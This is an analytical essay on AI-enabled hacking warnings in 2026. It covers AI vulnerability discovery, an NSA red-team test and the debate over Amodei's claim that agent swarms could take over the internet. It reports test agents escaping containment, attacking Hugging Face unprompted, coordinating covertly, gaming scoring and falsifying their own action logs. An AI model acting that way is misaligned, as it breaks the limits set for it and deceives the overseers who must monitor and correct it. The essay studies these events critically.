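Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* considers a similar complaint about AI companies' reports on criminals misusing their models. "It is marketing, and we can't forget that," the research firm wrote, but it argued that security teams would miss useful facts if they dismissed the reports as marketing, because only the AI companies can see how attackers use their systems. This is a good argument for reading them. Forrester then suggested that security chiefs use the reports as "ammo" to get more budget, which is the use that critics of the industry worry about.

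### What outsiders confirmed

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos on a simulated company network in April. A full attack took 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The institute noted that no defenders were responding to the attack, so the test could not show whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected company. The institute becomes more important when people worry about AI, but it chose the task itself and reported the seven failed attempts.

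Mozilla gave even better evidence. In April it released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 security flaws found with Mythos, and it later rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it was not a neutral judge of the model. Still, a company has little reason to invent hundreds of flaws in its own product, and Mozilla's programmers had to understand each flaw to fix it. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing* reports that others also vouched for the model's abilities.

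Mozilla said it had not seen any flaw in Firefox that an elite human researcher could not have found. This differed from more dramatic accounts, such as that of Stamos, who described a flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, and was "not sure how a human could have found that". In Firefox, AI's advantage was that it found flaws faster and more cheaply, which is still alarming because few researchers are that skilled and most software never gets their attention.

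The results from Firefox and curl can both be right. Firefox is a huge program that runs code from every website its users visit. Curl is far smaller, and its developers had already fixed many flaws that other AI tools had found. But the curl result is a reason not to rely on the model's own count. When Anthropic announced Mythos, its contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. Anthropic reasoned that if this rate held, the model had found thousands of serious flaws. This estimate is safer than extrapolating from a survey of cybercrime victims, because one mistaken report cannot add thousands to the total. But it still assumes that the unchecked reports were as good as the checked ones, and for curl four out of five were not.

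At the time of the announcement, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws Mythos had found. That supports Stamos's claim in March that AI companies had thousands of bugs they lacked the capacity to verify or patch.

### The test on classified systems

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. KIRO 7 reports that he attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

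*The Economist* quoted the remark three days later, and within a week people on social media were claiming that Anthropic's model had hacked the NSA. Shashank Joshi, the magazine's defence editor, replied that he had quoted Warner accurately but that the posts had left out crucial context, according to International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* explains that the NSA had used Mythos to probe its own networks in a red-team exercise, in which an organisation's own testers play the attacker. According to Tom's Hardware, the testers used Mythos together with other tools.

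Officials also corrected the senator's wording, saying that Mythos had quickly found flaws in the systems, not that it had exploited them. This difference matters as much as Brito and Watkins's distinction between trying a doorknob and entering the house. The public evidence for even this version was thin, since the Associated Press relied on a single unnamed official, according to The Next Web.

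Some experts doubted that the result was as extraordinary as it sounded. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) treats it as an example of how AI can speed up the search for bugs in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernise. The firm, which sells advice to security teams, recommended immediately dividing networks into separate parts and improving detection, then planning longer-term upgrades.

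Human testers have also broken into sensitive military systems quickly, so doing it within hours is not proof of superhuman skill. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, described a test in which two people got into a weapon system in an hour and fully controlled it within a day. Nobody has published how many systems the NSA tested, how serious the flaws were, or how long its own staff would have needed to find them. Classified networks are also normally cut off from the internet, so an outside attacker would first need a way in, which the NSA's testers already had.

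Rudd's statement still deserves some weight. The NSA is responsible for protecting many of these systems, so its director had reason to be embarrassed by the result, although he could also use it to ask for money. The story may have hurt Anthropic as well as helped it. The US Commerce Department cut off access to Mythos on 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, which affected customers such as JPMorgan, Apple and Amazon. Tom's Hardware linked the decision to the test, but the department may have had other reasons.

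### Which predictions have come true

Those who warned about AI were right that it can find serious flaws that programmers have overlooked for years, and that repairs would lag behind. They were also right that AI would write exploits, though this happened sooner than Stamos expected. He had predicted sophisticated exploits in six months to a year, but less than two weeks after his interview appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos, which could already write working ones in tests.

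By early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented an attack in which AI-written exploits did as much damage as NotPetya. Hackers had sabotaged refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, but they could have done so without AI. It is too soon to say that Mandia or Stamos was wrong to predict a flood of attacks, since Mandia's perfect storm could last until March 2028 and Stamos's period of upheaval until 2029. The warnings may also have helped prevent some attacks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, which attackers can no longer use against anyone who has updated Firefox, and the restrictions on Mythos kept it away from most criminals. Nobody can yet tell how much harm these precautions prevented.

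The intelligence agencies' forecast will be hard to judge even in hindsight. The agencies predicted models capable of overwhelming defences, which could come true without any victims, and "months" could mean three or eleven. The open letter's "limited window" is even vaguer. Neither timeframe would much help a hospital decide whether to replace its old computers this year or next.

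## The 2026 dispute over an AI takeover of the internet

In the spring of 2026, most of the warnings that AI would overwhelm computer defences came from security professionals. But in September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the whole internet, many security professionals replied that he was wrong.

### The attack on Hugging Face

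Amodei's warning grew out of an incident that summer. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

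*Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by the independent evaluator METR. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, dividing up the work, sharing discoveries and trying several ways of cheating the test's scoring system. Some risked their own scores to run experiments that might help the group. They also falsified some of the records of their own actions.

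The attack hurt nobody and did very little economic damage. The agents' cooperation was more worrying, and so was OpenAI's failure to notice it. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, says OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

More cases came to light in early September. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had left roughly 18,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers and tips for getting around restrictions. OpenAI acknowledged the episode. Researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages uploaded in May to RubyGems, a library of ready-made code, although DoNews points out that RubyGems had not confirmed the link. Anthropic had suspended some of its own tests after similar but milder incidents.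 *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that when the company resumed them, it blamed both faulty security and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

### What Amodei predicted

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a more capable swarm (a large group of cooperating agents) with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that "in 6–12 months such a swarm could be capable" of "taking over the ...". He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more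 powerful without proper safeguards.

Amodei predicted that a swarm would be able to take over the internet, not that it would do so. Like Panetta in 2012, he wrote about what an attacker "could" do, and he gave no probability, but he did give dates, which Panetta had not. His window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, so nobody can yet say that he was wrong about the timing. But if the internet is still working normally when the window closes, he could reply that a swarm had been capable of the takeover and had not attempted it.

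Even $200 billion in damage, the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, would be about twenty times the White House's estimate for NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack so far.

News reports dropped some of his qualifications. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported his warning that agent swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months, but left out the later date. Franzen's article gave the full range in its headline, but its first paragraph said "within half a year", which presented the earliest date as the latest. Three days after the essay appeared, DoNews reported that posts about it had more than 70 million views.

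### Martin's objection that there was no mechanism

Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the most detailed reply. He already doubted such predictions. In his essay *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* (Martin, 2025), he had recalled Panetta's warning and a 2010 *Economist* cover showing a Manhattan-like skyline under attack, noted that the predicted catastrophes had not happened, and asked whether AI would change that. His reply to Amodei, *AI pacing: the call and the claim*, separated the call for a slowdown from the claim about the internet.

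Martin said the claim "is not a credible warning". *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he said this because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many systems, how its botnet would survive, or how it would escape law enforcement. *AI Security Risks* (Brenner, 2026) adds that Martin thought the scenario required three decades of defences to be missing or to fail, including monitoring, networks divided into separate parts, and coordinated action against botnets. He called it "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning".

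The size of real botnets supports him on the first point. The four that the authorities disrupted in March 2026 had just over three million devices in total, less than 0.03 per cent of the well over ten billion connected to the internet. The rest run different software with different protections, so a flaw in one brand of camera doesn't help an attacker break into a bank's servers.

Variety in software offers less protection when a huge number of people use the same program. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, describes an experiment in which researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm for WeChat, a Chinese messaging app with more than a billion users. The worm could hijack an account, read its private messages and spread to the owner's contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Mythos had already found flaws in programs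 that are just as widely used. The defences on Martin's list protect only the organisations that use them. A month after he wrote, hackers got into French supermarket freezers whose owners had neglected the most basic of those defences.

History gives Martin less support on persistence, because some botnets have lasted a very long time. Researchers first identified Sality, a program that infects Windows computers, in 2003. Geller (2026) reports in *Government, industry partner to shut down long-running Sality botnet* that Sality was still running a botnet when the American government and the security vendor CrowdStrike acted to shut it down in September 2026. But Sality could last partly because most people had no reason to think about it. If a program seized the entire internet, every government and network operator in the world would be trying to remove it from the first hour. The larger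 a botnet's effects, the harder it is for it to persist, and Amodei's claim requires a botnet that is both as large and as persistent as possible.

Takedowns work, though often late. The one in March worked by seizing domains and servers, which some botnet operators already try to make harder to find. *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) describes a botnet, reported in October, that had compromised more than 3,400 servers and whose malware hides the location of its controlling computers in a poem. A swarm of capable agents could presumably set up new controlling computers faster than a court can order the seizure of old ones, but nobody has shown a swarm doing so against determined opponents. The Record reported that leaked Chinese documents describe efforts to build AI that moves through defended networks undetected. This suggests that at least one state thinks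 it is possible, though plans are weak evidence that the efforts will succeed.

The summer's events weakened Martin's appeal to monitoring more than the rest of the argument. OpenAI employs many people to watch what its models do, and it still missed a message board with tens of thousands of messages. However, an attack on millions of other people's machines would be far more conspicuous than agents talking to each other.

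Amodei may have left out the mechanism for good reason, since a convincing plan for taking over the internet would help criminals. He could still have shown it to outside experts and let them report whether it was plausible. In the same essay he promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so he had suitable reviewers in mind. Without such a review, readers had only his expectation that AI would keep improving quickly to connect a real incident to his dramatic conclusion.

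### Supercomputers and the cost of running a swarm

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not "unplug" an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work on information security at GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency, countered that the best models run only on extremely expensive, specialised machines that are effectively supercomputers. Because those machines are almost all in data centres, he saw "a zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run elsewhere.

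This is a strong answer to Coxon. A hijacked camera cannot run a model that needs a rack of specialised chips, and thousands of ordinary laptops cannot practically run one either. "Zero" is still too confident. Smaller models that need less hardware keep improving, and a swarm able to break into companies might break into one that owns the right machines, although people can find a data centre and switch it off.

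But Amodei's scenario does not require a model to copy itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to find a supercomputer, because OpenAI was already running them on its own supercomputer, and they could send commands over the internet from there. The hijacked devices in a botnet need only a small, ordinary program that obeys commands, like the one Mirai ran on cameras. If OpenAI noticed, it could stop the agents at once, but any program they had left on other people's devices would keep running without the agents to direct it.

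Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a related argument about cost. He told Sabin that traditional botnets cost their operators very little once they have hijacked the devices, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and the computing power to run it. He called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." If attackers use a commercial model, the company that sells it can see what they are doing and cut them off. If they use a freely available one, they can't be cut off but have to pay for the computing.

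How much computing costs would limit the agents depends on what they have to do. If they spent $5 of computing on breaking into each device, ten billion devices would cost $50 billion, more than any gang could pay. If they instead spent $50,000 on finding one flaw shared by ten million devices, and used an ordinary worm to spread, the cost would be half a cent per device. Lee's argument is therefore decisive against a swarm that uses AI to work out how to attack each device, but much weaker against one that uses AI to find a way in and ordinary code for everything else. Criminals also often charge their computing to stolen accounts.

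Someone also has to control the model. Commercial companies do catch criminals this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Sabin reports that some of the attackers switched to freely available models after running into Claude's safeguards. In the Hugging Face case, the attack happened even though OpenAI controlled the model and paid for the computing.

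Sabin also points out that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers, the programs that block dangerous requests, which limits what that attack can prove. An ordinary customer's agents would have been more restricted. This matters less for Amodei's argument than it seems to, because AI companies have to test their strongest models without restrictions to learn what the models can do, so the next dangerous swarm might well start the same way.

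### Security as an "excuse" for arguments about doom

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the vendor SentinelOne and teaches at Johns Hopkins University, thought the summer's attacks were worth taking seriously but objected to how people were using them. He thought the attacks should have led companies to strengthen their systems and politicians to discuss new policies, but instead cybersecurity was serving "essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". As he described the reasoning, AI will be able to hack everything, so it can control everything, so it will kill everyone.

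Guerrero-Saade is right that each link needs its own support. Breaking into a power company's office network does not give an intruder control of its generators, and even a long blackout would not kill everyone. His objection does not address other arguments for worrying about human extinction, which do not depend on hacking. It also has little bearing on Amodei's prediction, which covered only the first two links and measured the harm in dollars. The objection applies better to Coxon's interview than to the essay.

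Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the phone security company iVerify, said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and that it was more useful to ask what "take over" meant in practice. It could mean controlling every device, controlling enough traffic-routing equipment to decide who can communicate, or just being able to knock any website offline. Botnets can already knock most websites offline for a while. Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and compared it to the plot of a science-fiction story whose author never has to show how one thing leads to another.

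Jen Easterly, a former head of America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), disliked the tone of these replies. In a LinkedIn post that Brenner recommended to his readers, she teased her colleagues as "my beloved cybersnarkosphere". Her complaint about tone does not address the mechanism that Martin found missing, but she had a point about the mockery. People who laugh at the phrase "the entire internet" may forget that hundreds of agents had just attacked a company without instructions. Brenner blamed Amodei for the same problem, arguing that his exaggeration gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss the larger warning.

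### Security professionals who expected serious damage

Security professionals were divided. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms "can actually cause many billions in damage today". He said they would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have effects around the world. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm did not have to be perfect to be dangerous, because thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption.

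Neither man endorsed a takeover of the internet. Madduluri's version also includes the kind of mechanism that Amodei left out. That mechanism has a precedent in NotPetya, which spread through a software update. If researchers are right about RubyGems, AI agents have already tried to spread malicious code through a supplier that many programmers trust. The word "today" is harder to defend, since no swarm has yet caused damage on close to that scale.

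Matt Hartman, a former senior cybersecurity official at CISA, took a position between the two camps. He said people should not accept harmful behaviour by AI as inevitable, and that companies could limit their agents' permissions and monitor them for unusual activity. He admitted that these controls would make the agents slower and less capable. AI companies compete on speed and capability, so competition could keep them from applying controls they already know about.

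### What each side had to gain

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that when Amodei published his essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion, and winning the race he wanted to slow. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help whichever company was ahead. A warning that AI may soon be able to seize the internet also signals to investors that AI is extraordinarily powerful. In June, when Anthropic suggested pausing some research, Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, had already called the suggestion a "clever marketing trick", according to the Irish Examiner's *Anthropic call for AI pause a 'clever marketing trick'*.

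It would be an odd trick in some ways, because few companies tell prospective shareholders that their industry's products might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or ask governments to limit how fast they can improve what they sell. But Amodei committed Anthropic to little at the time. The only step it took on its own was to admit outside evaluators, which did not slow its training. In a sequel published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes that line in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His group, the AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible. By the time the sequel appeared, Anthropic's shares were trading, after what the Associated Press called the biggest public offering ever. The warning had evidently not frightened investors away, though Amodei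 could not have been sure of that in September.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April. Within hours of Amodei's essay, he agreed that companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Agreeing was slightly embarrassing for him because Amodei's main example was OpenAI's own agents. But his agreement is weak support for the botnet claim, because he endorsed the slowdown and said nothing about the internet.

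Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed a July petition calling for preparations to slow AI development, rejected this criticism. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he wrote that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere, and he suspected that people looked for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. He may be right about the signatories he knows, but sincere people can still overestimate a danger.

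The sceptics also had interests, which reporters examined less. SentinelOne sells software that detects attacks on computers, and Expel monitors its customers' networks. Both are defences of the kind that Martin said Amodei had ignored. Computer Weekly lists Martin as a managing director at the investment firm Paladin Capital, the chair of the security company CyberCX in Britain, and an adviser to two vendors. One of those vendors, Garrison Technology, paid for Hubback's study of exaggerated product claims. Martin also heads an institute for security chiefs at SANS, where Lee works, so those two critics are not entirely independent of each other.

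People usually accuse security companies of exaggerating threats, but here critics who work for such companies made one sound milder. Their account still roughly suits their employers, because an unstoppable swarm is bad for a security vendor's business, so it is less of a claim against interest than it first appears. Madduluri and Nelson also work for companies that sell security products and also described a danger that roughly suits them, yet they reached the opposite conclusion. Since the same interest can lead to either conclusion, it cannot explain why a particular person chose one of them.

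Opponents of AI regulation had their own reasons for wanting the sceptics to be believed. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups who oppose regulation were promoting attacks on anyone who warned about AI. He was writing about social media campaigns, not security professionals. He gives no reason to think that Martin or Tait took part, though opponents of regulation could quote both men without paying them.

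### How much of the prediction survives

Martin's objections are enough to reject the literal claim. They do not prove that a swarm could never take over the entire internet, but Amodei gave no reason to think that one could within a year, and the conflict between size and persistence is a good reason to think otherwise. Dhamani's question shows that the claim is also too vague to plan for. Tait's argument rules out a leading model escaping onto ordinary computers, at least with today's hardware, and Lee's makes it unlikely that criminals could afford to run a huge swarm for long.

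Those arguments apply much less to a smaller disaster. Suppose that agents inside an AI company's own data centre, acting without instructions, break into a popular software supplier and send out a destructive update. They would not have to copy themselves anywhere or pay for computing. They would not need a persistent botnet either. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, so a police operation months later would come too late. The supplier's defences might stop the agents, or the AI company might notice in time, although the events of the summer make it hard to rely on the company noticing. Damage in the billions is plausible, but nothing made public so far supports an estimate of hundreds of billions.

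The autumn's attacks did little to settle the dispute. The botnet that took its directions from a poem was tiny compared with Mirai, and France blamed Iranian state hackers for sabotaging its supermarkets. Neither attack was the work of a rogue swarm. Amodei's own agents, evaluators and rivals would be the first to know if such a swarm became much more capable, and most of what they know is secret.

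An uneventful year to September 2027 would therefore let both sides claim they were right. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, so he could credit the quiet year to better choices. A test would be more informative. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could release a swarm on a large simulated network, with human defenders trying to stop it, and publish how much of the network it captured and how long it kept control.

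## What separates the warnings that came true from those that did not

Nobody can judge Amodei's warning about the internet until September 2027, but most of the earlier warnings have had time to come true or fail. Judging the kind, size and timing of the predicted harm separately shows where those warnings tended to go wrong.

| Warning | Who gave it | What they stood to gain | Kind | Size | Timing |
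|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Programmers, consultancies, officials | Fees, sales, budgets | Right | Right for large organisations' vital systems, far too high for most others | Right, because the calendar set it |
| Cyber Pearl Harbor | Officials, contractors, authors | Budgets, powers, contracts, book sales | Right about states, wrong about terrorists | Far too high so far | Wrong, or no date |
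| Cybercrime costs trillions | McAfee, Cybersecurity Ventures | Sales, sponsorship | Right | Too high, probably by more than ten times for the $10.5 trillion | Nobody measured the forecast year |
| Factory passwords let strangers hijack devices | Columbia researchers | Academic credit, later a company | Right | About right | No date; Mirai came six years later |
| First murder through a connected device | IID, a vendor | Sales | No known case | No known case | Wrong (by the end of 2014) |
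| Refrigerator sending spam | Proofpoint, a vendor | Publicity | Probably wrong | Probably wrong | Reported as happening already |
| Toothbrush botnet | Fortinet, or the newspaper that quoted it | Publicity, readers | Wrong | Wrong | Reported as having happened |
| Hackable heart implants | MedSec, Muddy Waters | Profit from a falling share price | Right | Too high | No date for an attack |
| Flaws in AMD's chips | CTS Labs | Possibly share trading | Right | Too high | No date |
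| Refrigeration controllers open to attack | Claroty, a vendor | Sales | Right | About right | No date; an attack came in October 2026 |
| AI drives 80 per cent of ransomware | MIT Sloan, Safe Security | Sales, members, attention | Right that criminals used AI | Worthless figure | Reported as happening already |
| AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them | Security executives, AI companies, intelligence agencies | Sales, investment, budgets | Right | Open | Exploits came early; a flood of attacks is still open |
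| AI swarm takes over the internet | Amodei | Investment, influence over regulation | Open | Open, with no public evidence for it | Open until September 2027 |

In nine of the thirteen cases the danger existed, at least broadly. Only Columbia's warning about factory-default passwords and Claroty's about refrigeration controllers got its size about right. Both teams counted devices that strangers could already reach and did not put a figure on future damage. The damage forecasts that could be checked were all too high. Most forecasters had to guess who would attack, how skilfully, and how fast the victims would recover. The Y2K forecasters had no attacker to consider and still greatly overestimated failures in embedded chips.

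Few warners gave a date. Alex Stamos did, and was too cautious about how soon AI would write exploits.

Warnings backed by evidence that outsiders could check were more often right about the kind of danger. Outsiders could set a computer's clock forward, try a factory password or repair the flaws that Mythos had found in Firefox. Six of the thirteen warnings had such evidence (Y2K, passwords, implants, AMD's chips, refrigeration controllers and AI's bug-finding), and the danger was real in all six. It was real in three of the other seven, but two of those three claims, that cybercrime is costly and that criminals use AI, said little that was new.

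Part of this pattern is true by definition, though. CTS Labs said that AMD's chips had flaws, so reproducing the flaws proved it right. A harder test is whether the weakness later hurt anyone. Factory passwords did, through Mirai, and so did the Y2K bug in hospitals where repairers had missed it. Attackers hit refrigeration controllers in France, though perhaps not through the flaws Claroty described. There is no known attack on a patient's implant. Muddy Waters and CTS Labs also had real flaws to show, yet both described the consequences without restraint.

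The column on gains does little to separate the warnings that came true from those that did not, because almost everyone in it gained something. Claroty, which sells protection, was right, and the worthless ransomware figure came partly from a university. To find out whether having something to gain makes warnings worse, we would need a comparable set of warnings from people with nothing to gain.

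Thirteen cases can only give hints. Even if they were a random sample of all security warnings, nine out of thirteen would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39 to 91 per cent. But they are warnings that people argued about, so they probably over-represent flawed ones. Anthropic's leaders also appear in two cases, so the cases are not fully independent. And a list of warnings leaves out mistaken reassurances, such as James Lewis's view in 2020 that criminals would leave infrastructure alone, a year before the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

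### Which warnings people remember

People seldom remember a warning that somebody quietly acted on. They remember Y2K, which many now think was a hoax, and the experts who were right about al-Qaeda. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, gave an example of the forgotten kind in a speech covered in The CyberWire's *Crisis stability in the fifth domain* (2019). He used the phrase "the dogs that didn't bark" for the many companies that fended off NotPetya, which badly damaged many others.

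Small false alarms fade too. A contributor to the Atlantic Council's look back at the decade (2020) recalled one from 2011, when the American government likened an incident at a water pump in Springfield, Illinois, to Stuxnet before investigators found that an employee had logged in while on holiday.

Some warnings also come true by luck. A reader commenting on Clarke's essay *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette pointed out that anyone could start a blog for every major city, forecast a slump in each, and be right about a few. Suppose 1,000 people each warn that a different company will collapse, and 1% of those companies do. Ten people will seem to have foreseen a collapse, and nobody will interview the 990 who were wrong.

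The press may also reward exaggeration. Donella Meadows, an environmental writer who felt ignored on global warming, complained during the Y2K scare that the media first neglect warnings, which pushes alarmists to sound more alarming, and then cover the story in even more alarming terms. If she was right, the public is least likely to hear or remember the measured version of a warning.

Warners can later stretch their predictions to fit what happened. In a 2019 Cipher Brief interview, *Avoiding War in the Fifth Domain*, Clarke said that *Cyber War* had predicted a shift from criminals to states and from theft to destruction, and that all of this had happened. He was largely right, but he did not mention that the book had also described a fifteen-minute attack that killed thousands.

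Clarke and Knake wrote in their new book that a cyberattack was likely to provoke America's next major war, a prediction that could prove wrong. In the same interview, Clarke loosened it by allowing that the attack might instead be part of the war's opening volley. That version could hardly fail, since he also said that no country with such weapons would start a conventional war without using them.

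Another contributor to the Atlantic Council's review asked whether predictions of all-out cyberwar were naive or "simply premature", and thought time would tell. But waiting can only confirm a prediction that has no deadline, because the prediction could always still come true later.

### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

Researchers have studied false alarms more systematically in health and environmental regulation than in computer security. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined the complaint that cautious regulators often act against dangers that turn out not to exist. According to Hansen and Tickner's later chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the team searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation",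 interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most of the cases came from a few authors who complained of overreaction.

A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later science showed with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected danger was absent. Four cases met both conditions. Of the rest, 28 were real risks, 32 were undecided, and no regulator had acted on another 11. In another seven, critics had looked at only one of several risks, and in the last six, removing one risk would have created another.

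One of the four false alarms was the American swine flu scare of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 virus, and one died. The timing fitted three popular theories about when epidemics recur. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000. Critics in Congress suspected a scheme to enrich vaccine makers. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what scientists knew at the time, although a small British experiment had already suggested that the virus was mild. The other three concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

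Four out of 88 is less than 5 per cent, but the figure depends heavily on how the unsettled cases are counted. Among the 32 cases where regulators acted and the science is clear about the suspected risk, the four false alarms are one in eight. If every undecided case turned out to be a false alarm, the share of all 88 would be 41 per cent. The definition also excludes the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Large studies found no link, but the claim did harm even without regulatory action, because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

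The main published criticism is that the study was too quick to call risks real. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and colleagues had in effect required stronger evidence to declare a danger false than to declare it real. They concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

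The sample is useful because opponents of regulation had presumably put forward their best examples of false alarms, yet few held up. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some industries deliberately recruited experts to dismiss warnings about their products, so people who call a warning false can have an interest too. But the sample cannot show what share of all warnings are false, because many false ones never lead to regulation.

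The study was also mainly about whether a suspected risk existed, so a real but exaggerated risk would not count as a false alarm. By that standard, neither the Y2K bug nor AMD's flaws would be a false alarm, because both were real. The result therefore agrees with the security cases on whether warners identify the right kind of risk, but it doesn't show how well they judge a risk's size, which is where security warners did worst.

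### Clarke and Eddy's search for Cassandras

Clarke also tried to work out how to recognise a true warning in advance. He wrote *Warnings* (2017) with R. P. Eddy, who had also worked on the National Security Council. They call experts who correctly predict a disaster but are ignored "Cassandras", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke and Eddy accept that most predictions of doom come from cranks and that people are right to ignore them.

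*Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* sets out a "Cassandra coefficient" of 24 factors, which an analyst weighs by judgement rather than by formula (Garber, 2017). The factors concern the person who warns, the audience, the issue and the critics. In a video for Big Think, Clarke, who co-wrote the book, described the typical Cassandra as an internationally recognised expert who works from data, feels personally obliged to speak up and has never predicted a disaster before. Her critics, who are sometimes paid, attack her manner or her boldness but cannot fault her data. The event she predicts has often never happened before, so decision-makers find it hard to believe.

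Clarke and Eddy drew these criteria from seven past cases, including Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. In another Big Think video, Clarke said they had looked for people who "accurately predicted some future disaster". Choosing only people who were right makes it impossible to tell which of their traits made them right. If seventy data-driven experts were wrong for every seven with the same traits who correctly predicted a disaster, all seven cases in a book about the successful experts would show those traits, but only one in eleven experts with them would have been right.

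Many of the factors explain why people ignore a warning but don't indicate whether it is true. Decision-makers with other plans and no expertise will ignore a false prediction of an unprecedented event as readily as a true one. The predicted cyber Pearl Harbor would score well on several of the factors, since it was complex, enormous and unprecedented.

Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a blog post by a professional stock picker, applied the criteria to the warnings about Madoff, which the book counts among its successes, and concluded that they would have received a fairly low priority. The criteria gave "a firm 'maybe'" for several other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s and the dangers of dihydrogen monoxide, a joke name for water. The blogger also doubted that the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse was special, because thousands of equally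 competent people warn about particular companies and most deserve no attention.

One of Clarke's tests fits the security cases. At a talk reported in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, he said that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. MedSec's claims about implants held up under that kind of checking, while McAfee's trillion-dollar estimate did not. But an expert with sound data can still make a wild forecast. At the same event, Clarke said that the sea might rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, and set aside what he called the consensus of 3 metres by 2100. Even 6 metres by 2075 would require an average rise of about 10 centimetres a year, roughly twenty times the present rate. A method for finding experts who were wrongly ignored can easily favour whoever makes the most extreme prediction.

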